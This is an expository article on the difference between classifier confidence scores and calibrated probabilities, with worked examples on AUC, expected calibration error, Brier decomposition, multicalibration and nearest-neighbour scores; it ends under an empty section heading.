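# Confidence scores and calibrated probabilities in decision trees, nearest neighbours and rule lists

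## What is the difference between a confidence score and a probability?

A classifier is a function that assigns a case to a class based on the case's features. A spam filter uses the words of an email to label it "spam" or "not spam", and a credit model uses an applicant's income and payment history to predict "will default" or "will repay". When there are two classes, one is by convention called positive (Y = 1) and the other negative (Y = 0). A learning algorithm, or learner, builds the classifier from training data, which are past cases with known classes. Test data are cases with known classes that the learner has not seen, and are used to measure how well the classifier does on new cases.

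Most classifiers give each case a score as well as a label. The score is higher when the positive class is more likely, and a score between 0 and 1 is usually called a confidence score. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases by a series of questions about their features until each case reaches an end point, called a leaf. If 100 training cases reach a leaf and 90 of them are positive, every later case that reaches that leaf gets a score of 0.9 (Provost and Domingos, 2003, *Tree Induction for Probability-Based Ranking*).

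A confidence score can be right in one sense and wrong in another. It may put cases in the right order, match the frequency of positives among cases with the same score (so that 90 percent of cases scored 0.9 are positive), or give the correct chance for each individual case.

### Ranking, calibration and the true conditional probability

A score ranks cases well if positive cases tend to get higher scores than negative ones. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the ROC curve"), which is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. If C is the number of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case has the higher score, D the number in which it has the lower score and T the number of ties, then AUC = (C + T/2) / (C + D + T), in the notation of *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026). A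 perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and 0.5 means no ranking power. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged. *Beyond ECE* (2026) points out that a pair the classifier ranks correctly with a confidence of 0.51 counts for as much as one with 0.99.

Calibration concerns the numerical values. A score is calibrated if, among all cases that get the score s, a share s is positive:

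P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s, for every value s that the classifier gives.

Calibration, an idea from weather forecasting, is a property of a whole set of forecasts and cannot be judged from one case. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes an explanation that used to be on the UK Met Office's website. Over many days with an 80 percent forecast of rain, it should rain on about 80 percent of them, and a single dry day does not make the forecast wrong. The survey also reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of these were between 40 and 49 percent, and it rained after eight of them, while perfect calibration would have meant about seven.

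The true conditional probability, P(Y = 1 | X = x), is the frequency of the positive class among all cases with exactly the same features. Most people mean this when they ask for "the probability" that this particular patient is ill or this borrower will default. Nobody observes it, however. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, stress that the data contain only outcomes, each a 0 or a 1. With a dozen features, every case may be unique, which leaves no frequency to count. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, call a classifier "instance-wise calibrated" if it matches the true conditional probability everywhere, and consider this very difficult to achieve in practice. The ordinary definition of calibration is weaker, because it averages over all the cases that share a score.

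### A worked example

Suppose 400 patients fall into four groups of 100 according to their test results, and 20, 40, 60 and 80 of them respectively have a disease. The base rate, the share of positive cases in the whole population, is 200/400 = 0.5. The table shows four scores that a classifier might give the patients.

| Score | Group A (20 ill) | Group B (40 ill) | Group C (60 ill) | Group D (80 ill) | AUC | Calibrated? |
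|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | yes |
| Square of the true probability | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.75 | no |
| Base rate for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | yes |
| Groups merged in pairs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | yes |

There are 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs of an ill and a healthy patient. Ranking patients by their true probabilities puts 26,000 pairs in the right order and 6,000 in the wrong order, and leaves 8,000 tied. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (26,000 + 4,000) / 40,000 = 0.75. Even the true probabilities give an AUC well below 1 here, because some patients in group A are ill and some in group D are healthy, and the test results are not enough to identify them.

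Squaring the probabilities keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.75, but the scores are no longer calibrated. Of the 100 patients with a score of 0.64, 80 are ill, and the average score is 0.30 although half of all patients are ill. A hospital with room for 100 patients could still use these scores to admit the 100 at highest risk, but it could not weigh the risk of illness against the cost of a treatment without first correcting them.

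Giving everyone the base rate has the opposite fault. All 400 patients get a score of 0.5 and half of them are ill, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. But every pair is tied, so the AUC is 0.5 and the scores cannot be used to tell patients apart. Shaker and Hüllermeier compare such a predictor to a football forecaster who gives the home side a 60 percent chance in every match. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which the constant prediction has a lower measured calibration error on a finite sample than the true probabilities.

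Base-rate predictors can also arise by accident. In *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, Zadrozny and Elkan ran C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, on records of 95,412 past donors to a charity, of whom about 5 percent gave again. C4.5 prunes branches that do not seem to improve accuracy, and on these data it removed all of them. The single remaining leaf predicted that nobody would donate, which made it 95 percent accurate. It gave every past donor the same score, the base rate, so the scores could not help the charity choose whom to write to.

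One of the two faults is easier to repair than the other. Taking square roots fully restores the squared scores, but any function of a constant is another constant. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) makes the general point, using "discrimination" to mean ranking power: "Discrimination is the hard part. Calibration is the fixable part." It supports this with a proposition about maps from old scores to new ones. A strictly increasing map leaves the AUC unchanged, as *Beyond ECE* states, but *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* claims this for any non-decreasing map, which is too strong. The step from the first row of the table to the last is a non-decreasing map (0.2 and 0.4 become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 become 0.7), and it lowers the AUC from 0.75 to 0.70 because it creates new ties.

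The merged scores in the last row are calibrated, since 60 of the 200 patients with a score of 0.3 are ill, as are 140 of the 200 with a score of 0.7. They rank patients fairly well, and they lie on the same side of 0.5 as the true probabilities, so the labels "ill" and "healthy" are as accurate as the features allow. But they differ from the true probability by 0.1 for every patient. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a more extreme example, in which a calibrated cancer classifier assigns a risk of 0.6 to a group of people. Everyone in one subgroup could have cancer, compared with only 20 percent of another. If the two subgroups are the same size and make up the whole group, the average is exactly 0.6 and the calibration is perfect. The resulting error is called grouping loss.

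Two calibrated classifiers can disagree about the same case. Gopalan and Hu describe a day for which one calibrated forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of rain and another gives 30 percent. Both forecasts can meet the definition of calibration because each number is an average over a different set of days. Calibration therefore does not single out one number as *the* probability for a case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that the research literature often confuses calibrated scores with true probabilities. They blame loose use of the term "posterior probabilities", which can refer to either, and incorrect plain-English definitions of calibration. Some authors define the terms correctly but then assume that the two are close.

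Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012) prove in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* that a score must equal the true conditional probability if it is calibrated and has the highest AUC that any score could have. A score with the highest possible AUC is a strictly increasing function c of the true probability. All cases with score s therefore have the same true probability p, where c(p) = s, and a fraction p of them is positive. Calibration requires that fraction to be s, so p = s. In the table, the squared scores meet only the ranking condition, and the merged scores meet only the calibration condition.

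The theorem is hard to use as a check because it depends on the best possible ranking, which nobody knows in practice. An AUC of 0.70 may be the highest the features allow, or the classifier may have grouped dissimilar cases together.

### Learners that aim at labels and learners that aim at probabilities

Whether a score is calibrated depends partly on what the learner was designed to do. A non-probabilistic learner is designed to predict the correct labels, and its score is a by-product. For example, a support vector machine draws a boundary between the classes, and its score is a signed distance from that boundary, which need not lie between 0 and 1.

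The penalty it minimises in training, the hinge loss, shows why the distance says little about probability. For a positive case with score s the penalty is 1 − s, or zero once s exceeds 1. For a negative case it is 1 + s, or zero once s falls below −1. If the true conditional probability is p, the expected penalty for a score between −1 and 1 is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 + s) = 1 + s(1 − 2p).

This is a straight line in s, so its lowest point is at s = 1 if p is above one half and at s = −1 if p is below. The ideal score gives the correct label but no other information about p, so cases with p = 0.51 and p = 0.99 have the same ideal score.

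Logistic regression, the standard contrast, assumes that the true conditional probability has the form 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum of the features. It picks the weights that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the labels that actually occurred. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to a case that turns out positive and 0.2 to one that turns out negative, its likelihood on those two cases is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. *Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) shows that maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the observed class. For a case with true probability p, the expected log-loss is lowest at z = log(p / (1 − p)), which determines p exactly. Menon and colleagues distinguish the logistic loss from the hinge loss on this basis, since the optimal score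 under the hinge loss does not determine p.

Fitting by likelihood does not guarantee calibration, however. Kull and colleagues note that logistic regression gives calibrated probabilities only if its assumption about the form of the probability holds, and it may not hold for real data. A weaker property, which the scikit-learn user guide *Probability calibration* calls the "balance property", does not depend on that assumption. If the model has a constant term and no penalty on its weights, its average predicted probability on the training data equals the share of positives there. A predictor that gives the base rate for every case also has this property.

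Nearest-neighbour methods, rule lists and decision trees are closer to non-probabilistic methods than to probabilistic ones. A nearest-neighbour method classifies a case by the classes of the most similar training cases, and a rule list applies the first rule whose conditions the case meets. Their confidence scores are typically proportions of training cases, such as the proportion of the nearest neighbours that belong to a class, or of the cases meeting a rule's conditions. Provost and Domingos observe that researchers had judged decision trees mostly by accuracy and small size, and that the methods which did well on those criteria made the probability estimates worse.

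The distinction between a confidence score and a probability is least clear at the leaf of a decision tree. If a leaf has N training cases, k of them positive, and every case in it has the same unknown probability p of being positive, the likelihood is p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k), which is highest at p = k/N. The leaf frequency is thus a maximum-likelihood estimate, like the weights of a logistic regression. Kull and colleagues accordingly list decision trees among the algorithms "designed to yield well-calibrated probabilities", while Zadrozny and Elkan deny that the raw leaf frequencies are accurate conditional probabilities. The two statements are compatible. The frequencies are optimal on the training data for a given set of leaves, but the learner chose those leaves using the same labels, and the likelihood calculation does not account for that choice.

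Naive Bayes also blurs the distinction between a confidence score and a probability, even though it is a probabilistic model. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, derive it from Bayes' theorem. The model multiplies the base rate of each class by the probability of each feature value within that class, then picks the class with the largest product. It is called "naive" because it assumes that the features are independent of one another within each class. When they are not, the model counts the same evidence several times.

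Kull and colleagues work out an extreme case, in which k features are all copies of a single feature that is itself a calibrated probability x. Naive Bayes then returns the score

xᵏ / (xᵏ + (1 − x)ᵏ).

With three copies, the four patient groups from the table would get scores of about 0.02, 0.23, 0.77 and 0.98 instead of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The scores keep their order and stay on the same side of 0.5, so the AUC and the labels don't change. But only 80 of 100 patients in the group with a score of 0.98 are ill.

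Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but in practice too, naive Bayes can give the best available labels when its probabilities are badly wrong. Domingos and Pazzani found that it was more accurate than C4.5 on 19 of 28 data sets, although many of those data sets clearly violated its independence assumption. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) report that naive Bayes pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1, whereas bagged trees, which average many decision trees, gave well-calibrated probabilities in their experiments. Whether a learner is based on a probability model is therefore a poor guide to whether its scores match observed frequencies.

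## How can scores be tested for calibration, and what do the tests miss?

Testing calibration means comparing scores with outcomes on test data. If a classifier gives only a few different scores, as a decision tree with two leaves does, one can compare each score with the fraction of positives among the cases that received it. Logistic regression, however, may give every test case a different score. Each group then contains one case, and its observed frequency is 0 or 1 whatever the true probability.

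### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The usual solution is to group cases with similar scores into bins. A common choice is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals, sort the test cases into them, and calculate the mean score and the share of positives in each. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share of positives on the vertical. Calibrated scores give points close to the diagonal. The scores in a bin are too high if its point falls below the diagonal and too low if it falls above.

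Older diagrams put each point at the middle of its bin, and Silva Filho and colleagues show that this can mislead. Suppose that four cases score 0 and one of them is positive, while four others score 1 and three are positive. With two bins, the middles are 0.25 and 0.75, which exactly match the observed frequencies, so the diagram looks perfect even though every score is off by 0.25.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between mean score and observed frequency:

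ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − s̄_b|

Here N is the number of test cases, n_b is the number in bin b, ȳ_b is the share of positives in that bin and s̄_b is its mean score. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 cases and five bins.

| Scores in the bin | Cases | Mean score | Positives | Share of positives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
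| 0.3 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Weighting each gap by its number of cases gives an ECE of about 0.19. More than half of this comes from the seven cases scored 0.7 or 0.8, of which only two are positive.

### Why ECE depends on the bins and the sample size

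The ECE for the same 30 cases changes with the choice of bins. With a single bin, the mean score is 0.42 and the share of positives is 0.33, so the ECE is 0.09. With a separate bin for each of the 12 different scores, the ECE is 0.24. Wide bins hide errors because scores that are too high cancel out those that are too low.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can only understate the true calibration error. They also show that for any choice of bins and any classifier with continuous scores, there is a population in which the scores are far too low for half of each bin and far too high for the other half. The binned error is then 0, while the true error is at least 0.49. They also compared an image classifier's score for its most likely label with how often that label was correct, and measured an error of about 0.02 with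 the customary 15 bins. With finer bins, they found that the true error was at least twice as large.

ECE can also be too high when data are limited, because it uses absolute gaps, so chance deviations in different bins don't cancel out. If a bin holds 13 cases that each have a score and a true probability of 0.5, the observed frequency will differ from 0.5 by 0.11 on average. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier with samples of 200 cases and 15 bins, and the measured error was consistently large. The best number of bins grew with the sample size, and bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased results than bins of equal width.

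These biases can change which recalibration method appears best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of ten image classifiers. The best method according to the standard ECE was also the best according to their most careful estimate of the true error for only three of the ten. They proposed a variant of ECE that uses as many equal-sized bins as possible while the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next, and its results matched the careful estimate's for seven.

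*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), the most thorough recent survey of such measures, lists seven faults of ECE. One is that ECE depends on sample size, which makes results from test sets of different sizes hard to compare. Another is that it depends on the scale of the probabilities. If a classifier gives a score of 0.001 to events that happen 1 percent of the time, the score is too low by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.009.

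Lane counts 82 calibration metrics, and researchers have recently added about ten a year. Some fit a smooth curve to the outcomes instead of using bins, so a tiny change in one score cannot move a case into another bin. Others sort the cases by score and compare running totals of scores and outcomes. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes ECE as still the most commonly used measure.

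An ECE above zero is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration unless one knows what a calibrated classifier would get on the same number of cases. One can simulate this by drawing a random outcome for each test case, using its score as the probability of a positive, then calculating the ECE, and repeating both steps many times. If the real ECE is well above the simulated ones, chance is unlikely to explain it. Lane cautions that with enough data almost any real classifier will fail such a test, so the size of the error matters more than whether the classifier passes.

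A small decision tree gives only a few distinct scores, so each can have its own bin, and errors at different scores cannot cancel out. Sampling noise remains, and it is worst for leaves that few test cases reach.

### The Brier score and log-loss

Two older measures need no bins because they compare each score directly with the outcome. The Brier score is the mean of (s − y)², where s is the score and y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Some authors sum the squared differences for both classes, which doubles the result. The log-loss, which logistic regression minimises, averages −log(s) for positive cases and −log(1 − s) for negative ones.

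Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that the expected penalty is lowest when the score equals the true probability, and only then. For the Brier score, the expected penalty of a case with true probability p is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the score, so the best choice is s = p. The absolute difference |s − y| is not proper because its expected value, like that of the hinge loss, is a straight line in s. A case with p = 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.48 if the score is 0.6 but only 0.40 if the score is 1.

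The two rules differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for one case is at most 1. With natural logarithms, the log-loss of a positive case is 2.3 for a score of 0.1, 4.6 for 0.01 and 6.9 for 0.001, and it keeps growing as the score approaches 0. A single positive case with a score of 0 has infinite log-loss, which makes the mean over the whole test set infinite too.

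A decision tree leaf with only negative training cases has a leaf frequency of 0. If a single positive test case reaches that leaf, the tree's log-loss is infinite, however good its other scores are. Lane says a severe penalty is reasonable because a good forecaster should not give zero probability to something that can happen. But Lane also points out that real data contain some wrong labels, and one of them could decide the result.

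### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

A Brier score is hard to interpret by itself. As Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out, 0.15 could be the best possible result on a noisy problem or a poor result on an easy one. A decomposition that Kull and Flach published in 2015 separates these possibilities. Let S be the score of a random case, C the frequency of positives among all cases with that score, and Q the case's true conditional probability. Then

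E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The terms on the right are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible noise. The calibration loss measures how far each score is from the frequency of the outcome among cases given that score. The grouping loss arises when cases with different true probabilities share a score. The irreducible noise remains even if every score equals the true probability. The log-loss decomposes similarly, with a different measure of distance.

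For example, a population might consist of four equally large groups with true probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. A decision tree puts the first two groups in one leaf and the last two in another, so the frequencies of positives in the leaves are 0.75 and 0.25. Because the training sample was slightly unrepresentative, the tree gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Its calibration loss is 0.05² = 0.0025. Each group's true probability differs from the frequency in its leaf by 0.15, so the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225. The irreducible noise is the average of 0.09, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.09, which is 0.165.

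| Scores | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible noise | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.499 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.165 | 0.1875 | 0.562 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.165 | 0.19 | 0.570 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | 0.165 | 0.25 | infinite |

The last two rows have the same Brier score for different reasons. Scores of 1 and 0 are badly calibrated, and replacing them with 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.1875. The base rate is already calibrated, so recalibrating it would not lower its score. The tree has to split its leaves further to lower the Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.165.

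The table also shows why the Brier score cannot be used to compare calibration alone. The slightly miscalibrated tree has a better score (0.19) than the perfectly calibrated base rate (0.25). Lane describes low values as a sign of a well-calibrated model, which is true of values close to 0 because none of the three parts can be negative. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting ECE together with a proper scoring rule, which guards against mistaking a useless constant for a good classifier.

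In decision trees, reducing one part of the loss can increase another. Shaker and Hüllermeier explain that adding leaves tends to lower the grouping loss, because the cases in each leaf are more alike, but tends to raise the calibration loss, because each leaf frequency rests on fewer training cases. In their small example, which is much like the one above, the expected Brier score, counted for one class, is 0.25 for a tree with no splits and 0.19 for a tree with one. It rises to about 0.38 if the tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single class.

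Of the three parts, only the calibration loss can be estimated directly, because it requires just the scores and outcomes. The other two depend on the true probabilities, which are unobserved.

### Different cases behind the same score

Different leaves of a decision tree can have the same score. Shaker and Hüllermeier draw a tree in which two leaves both have a score of 1/4. Calibration requires only that a quarter of the cases in the two leaves together are positive. If the leaves contain the same number of cases, their real frequencies of positives could be 0.05 and 0.45.

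Such coincidences become more common as leaves get smaller. A leaf with four training cases can only have a frequency of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If every leaf is pure, the tree has only two scores, no matter how many leaves it has, so its reliability diagram has only two points. Checking each leaf separately is a stricter test, and it requires only that every leaf has enough test cases.

Even within one leaf, some kinds of cases may be positive more often than others. Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a way to look for such differences in any classifier. They take test cases with similar scores and fit a decision tree to half of them to find regions of the feature space where the frequency of positives differs. They use the other half to measure the frequency in each region. If cases with a score of 0.7 divide into two equal regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the average matches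 the score, but the grouping loss is at least 0.1² = 0.01.

The raw estimate tends to be too high because small regions differ from each other by chance and because a bin mixes cases with slightly different scores. The method subtracts an estimate of each effect. The result is a lower bound, because there may be further differences inside the regions. A high value is therefore a reason to reject a classifier, but a value near zero does not prove that its scores are close to the true probabilities.

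Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. On 30,000 images in other styles, such as paintings, toys and tattoos, they found substantial grouping loss in most of the classifiers. Recalibration did not remove it. After recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt, was well calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. On ordinary photographs there was little or no measurable grouping loss. A language model that sorted questions by topic also had grouping loss on topics it had not been trained on, with no sign of it on familiar ones. The problem therefore seems to be worst for cases unlike the classifier's training data, although these experiments covered only neural networks.

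### Why individual probabilities cannot be certified

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that without further assumptions, even a very large test set cannot show whether a score is right for each individual case. She considers methods that use a sample to give an interval for the true conditional probability of a new case. The interval must contain that probability in, say, 90 percent of cases, whatever the population looks like. Her result applies when every exact combination of features has zero probability, as with continuous measurements, so that no two cases are identical.

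Two hypothetical populations show the difficulty. In the first, everyone has a true probability of 0.5. In the second, each person's features fully determine the outcome, so every true probability is 0 or 1, but the pattern is so intricate that past cases don't help predict new ones. Samples from the two populations look the same because no two people in them have exactly the same features. A method that works for both must therefore give intervals that usually contain 0.5 and also contain the actual outcome, 0 or 1, in 90 percent of cases.

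Barber derives from this a minimum average length for intervals. If everyone's true probability is 0.5, a 90 percent interval must have an average length of at least 0.9. If everyone's true probability is 0.9, the minimum is still 0.5. These limits do not shrink as the sample grows.

A method can get around the result by assuming, for instance, that similar cases have similar probabilities, which lets it learn about one case from its neighbours. The interval is then only as trustworthy as the assumption. Repeated observations of identical cases would also help, and these are possible when the features are a few yes-or-no questions.

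The alternative is to ask about groups instead of individuals. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, consider a fixed division of all cases into B groups, such as the leaves of a finished decision tree. They use fresh labelled cases to estimate the frequency of positives in each group. With probability at least 1 − α, the error in every group is at most

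√(2V × ln(3B/α) / n) + 3 × ln(3B/α) / n,

where n is the number of fresh cases in the group and V is the variance of their outcomes. For a tree with 10 leaves, α = 0.1 and an observed frequency of 0.3, the margin is about 0.07 with 1,000 cases in the leaf and 0.33 with 100. This needs no assumption about the shape of the population, only that the fresh cases come from the same population as the future ones. But the guarantee covers the average in each leaf, and individuals in it may still differ.

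Gupta and colleagues also prove that some recalibration methods cannot have such a guarantee. If a classifier's scores are continuous and a method always maps different scores to different new ones, the groups stay as fine as before. No such method is guaranteed to approach calibration for every classifier and population, even with unlimited data. Platt scaling, one of the most popular methods, is of this kind. It may still work well on a particular data set if certain assumptions about the data hold.

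### Calibration within many subgroups

A third option, between calibration for the whole population and for each individual, is to require calibration in many overlapping subgroups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Their motivating example is a lender that predicts whether people will repay a loan. In one disadvantaged community few people do, and the lender gives every member the same low score, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The scores are perfectly calibrated for the community but unfair to the members who are likely to repay.

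Calibration in every possible subgroup would solve this, but it would essentially require the true probability for each person. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead require a classifier to be calibrated, up to a small error α, in every subgroup on a specified list. The list can be very long. It might contain every sufficiently large group defined by a combination of four features, or every group defined by a small decision tree. In the example with four groups, the scores 0.75 and 0.25 would fail if the list included the group with a true probability of 0.9.

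The algorithm starts with any set of scores and searches for a subgroup in which cases with similar scores have a frequency of positives noticeably different from those scores. It shifts the scores towards the observed frequency and searches again. Each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities on average, so the final scores have no greater squared error than the original ones.

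The main difficulty is the amount of labelled data needed. In the simplest version of their analysis, the required number of labelled cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, but also with 1/α⁶, where α is the permitted error. Halving α therefore multiplies the requirement by 64, though they later improve this bound.

Practical tests use much shorter lists of groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) checks fixed, interpretable groups, such as those defined by applicants' ethnicity, sex and race in 114,185 mortgage records. A short list is easy to audit, but a classifier can pass the test and still be miscalibrated on a subgroup left off the list. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reduces this risk by generating subgroups at random from the features, and applies the idea to US census data and records from a 1998 data-mining competition.

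Decision trees can do worse on such tests than other methods. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) covers cases where the data do not record group membership, so a second model has to predict it. In its census experiments, logistic regression and random forests, which average many trees, were already well calibrated in the subgroups, and further correction brought no benefit. A single decision tree was badly miscalibrated in some of the predicted groups, and correction helped.

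Trees can also correct poorly calibrated scores. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) adds the output of many small trees, each with two levels of splits, to the existing scores. The trees use the original score and group membership as features and minimise the squared error, so the method does not need to bin the scores first.

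## What does the share of agreeing neighbours measure?

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier simply stores its training cases. To score a new case, it finds the k stored cases closest to it and counts how many are positive:

score = (positives among the k nearest training cases) / k.

The usual measure of closeness is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between two examples' feature values. The features need similar scales, because otherwise an income in dollars would count for far more than an age in years.

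With k neighbours, the score has only k + 1 possible values. With five neighbours, these are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) uses a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 10, which has 11 possible scores, as an example of a classifier with a small, fixed set of scores.

The share of agreeing neighbours estimates the true probability of the predicted class given the new case's features. Few training cases, if any, have exactly the same features as the new one, so the method uses the most similar ones instead. The estimate can be wrong because k outcomes are a small sample, and because the neighbours may have different true probabilities from the new case.

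### Variance and bias

If all k neighbours have the same true probability p of being positive as the new case, the number of positives among them follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. The score then has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/k. For p = 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.22 with 5 neighbours, 0.07 with 50 and 0.02 with 500.

A larger k reduces this noise, but the extra neighbours are farther away and more likely to have true probabilities that differ from the new case's. The bias is the neighbours' average true probability minus that of the new case. The expected squared difference between the score and the true probability is the squared bias plus the variance, so the best k balances the two.

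With many features, even the nearest neighbours are far away. Suppose 12,800 training cases are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 and one dimension per feature. A smaller cube that holds 17 of them on average has sides of 0.04 if there are two features, but 0.72 if there are 20. With 20 features, the neighbours therefore come from almost three quarters of each feature's range.

Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, measured the effect in a simulation. A case was positive exactly when its first feature exceeded 0.5, and the other features were irrelevant. With 12,800 training cases, the mean squared error of the scores was 0.002 with two features and 0.083 with 20. With 20 features and only 100 training cases, it was 0.165, so 128 times as much data only halved the error. Friedman chose this example to make the problem severe, but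 notes that features in real data are often strongly related, which reduces the effective number of dimensions.

Both errors disappear as the number of training cases, n, grows, provided that k grows without limit and k/n, the fraction of the cases used for each score, shrinks to 0. Setting k to the square root of n meets both conditions. With 10,000 training cases k is 100, or 1 percent of them, and with a million it is 1,000, or 0.1 percent. Stone (1977) proved in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* that such nearest-neighbour estimates are consistent, meaning that their average error goes to 0 as the training set grows. The result holds however the true probability varies with the features. Devroye, Gyorfi and colleagues (1994) proved a stronger form of convergence in *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates* for the case where k also grows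 faster than log n.

These theorems are compatible with Barber's result that no method can give short intervals that are valid for individual probabilities in every population. Consistency means that the error approaches zero as the training set grows, but it doesn't limit how large the error can be for a given training set.

### Why an unbiased score can be miscalibrated

A score with no bias can still be miscalibrated because of sampling noise. Suppose that every case has a true probability of 0.2 and k is 5. The neighbours are then representative, and the average score is 0.2. By chance, 33 percent of cases have no positive neighbours and get a score of 0, while 5 percent have three and get 0.6. The frequency of positives is 0.2 in both groups, because the neighbours' outcomes don't affect the new case's outcome.

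The table compares this population with the four equal groups of patients from the earlier example, whose true probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. It assumes that each patient's five neighbours come from the patient's own group.

| Score | Share of cases, all with p = 0.2 | Frequency of positives | Share of cases, four patient groups | Frequency of positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 0.20 | 10.4% | 0.25 |
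| 0.2 | 41.0% | 0.20 | 18.8% | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 20.5% | 0.20 | 20.8% | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 5.1% | 0.20 | 20.8% | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 0.20 | 18.8% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.20 | 10.4% | 0.75 |

In the four patient groups, risk rises with the score, but the scores exaggerate the differences in risk. Only 75 percent of patients with a score of 1 are ill, while 25 percent of those with a score of 0 are ill. The ECE is 0.13 in the first population and 0.11 in the second. Unlimited test data would remove the inflation in ECE that a small test set causes, but it would not remove these errors, because the noise is in the scores themselves.

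The same thing happens with any unbiased but noisy frequency. An unbiased score equals the true probability plus noise that averages zero for each case, so the variance of the scores is the variance of the true probabilities plus the variance of the noise. A calibrated score equals the average true probability of all the cases that share it. Averaging cannot increase variance, so calibrated scores vary no more than the true probabilities do. A score can therefore be both unbiased and calibrated only if it has no noise. Among the patients, the scores have a variance of 0.09, which is more than the true probabilities' variance of 0.05.

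With a single neighbour, every score is 0 or 1. If all cases have a true probability of 0.2, a fifth of them get a score of 1, and only a fifth of those are positive. Among the patients, 60 percent of those with a score of 1 are ill, compared with 40 percent of those with a score of 0. If the scores are unbiased, the expected Brier score for a case with true probability p and k neighbours is p(1 − p)(1 + 1/k). This is twice the expected Brier score of the true probability with one neighbour, and 1.2 times with five.

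Too small a k tends to make scores too extreme, but the bias from too large a k can make them too moderate. Suppose that a single feature determines the class, with positives above 0.5, and that k is large enough to make the noise negligible. A case slightly above 0.5 has some neighbours below 0.5 and might get a score of 0.75, even though all cases with that score lie above 0.5 and are therefore positive. If k equals the size of the training set, every case gets the base rate.

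### Weighting, smoothing and the choice of k

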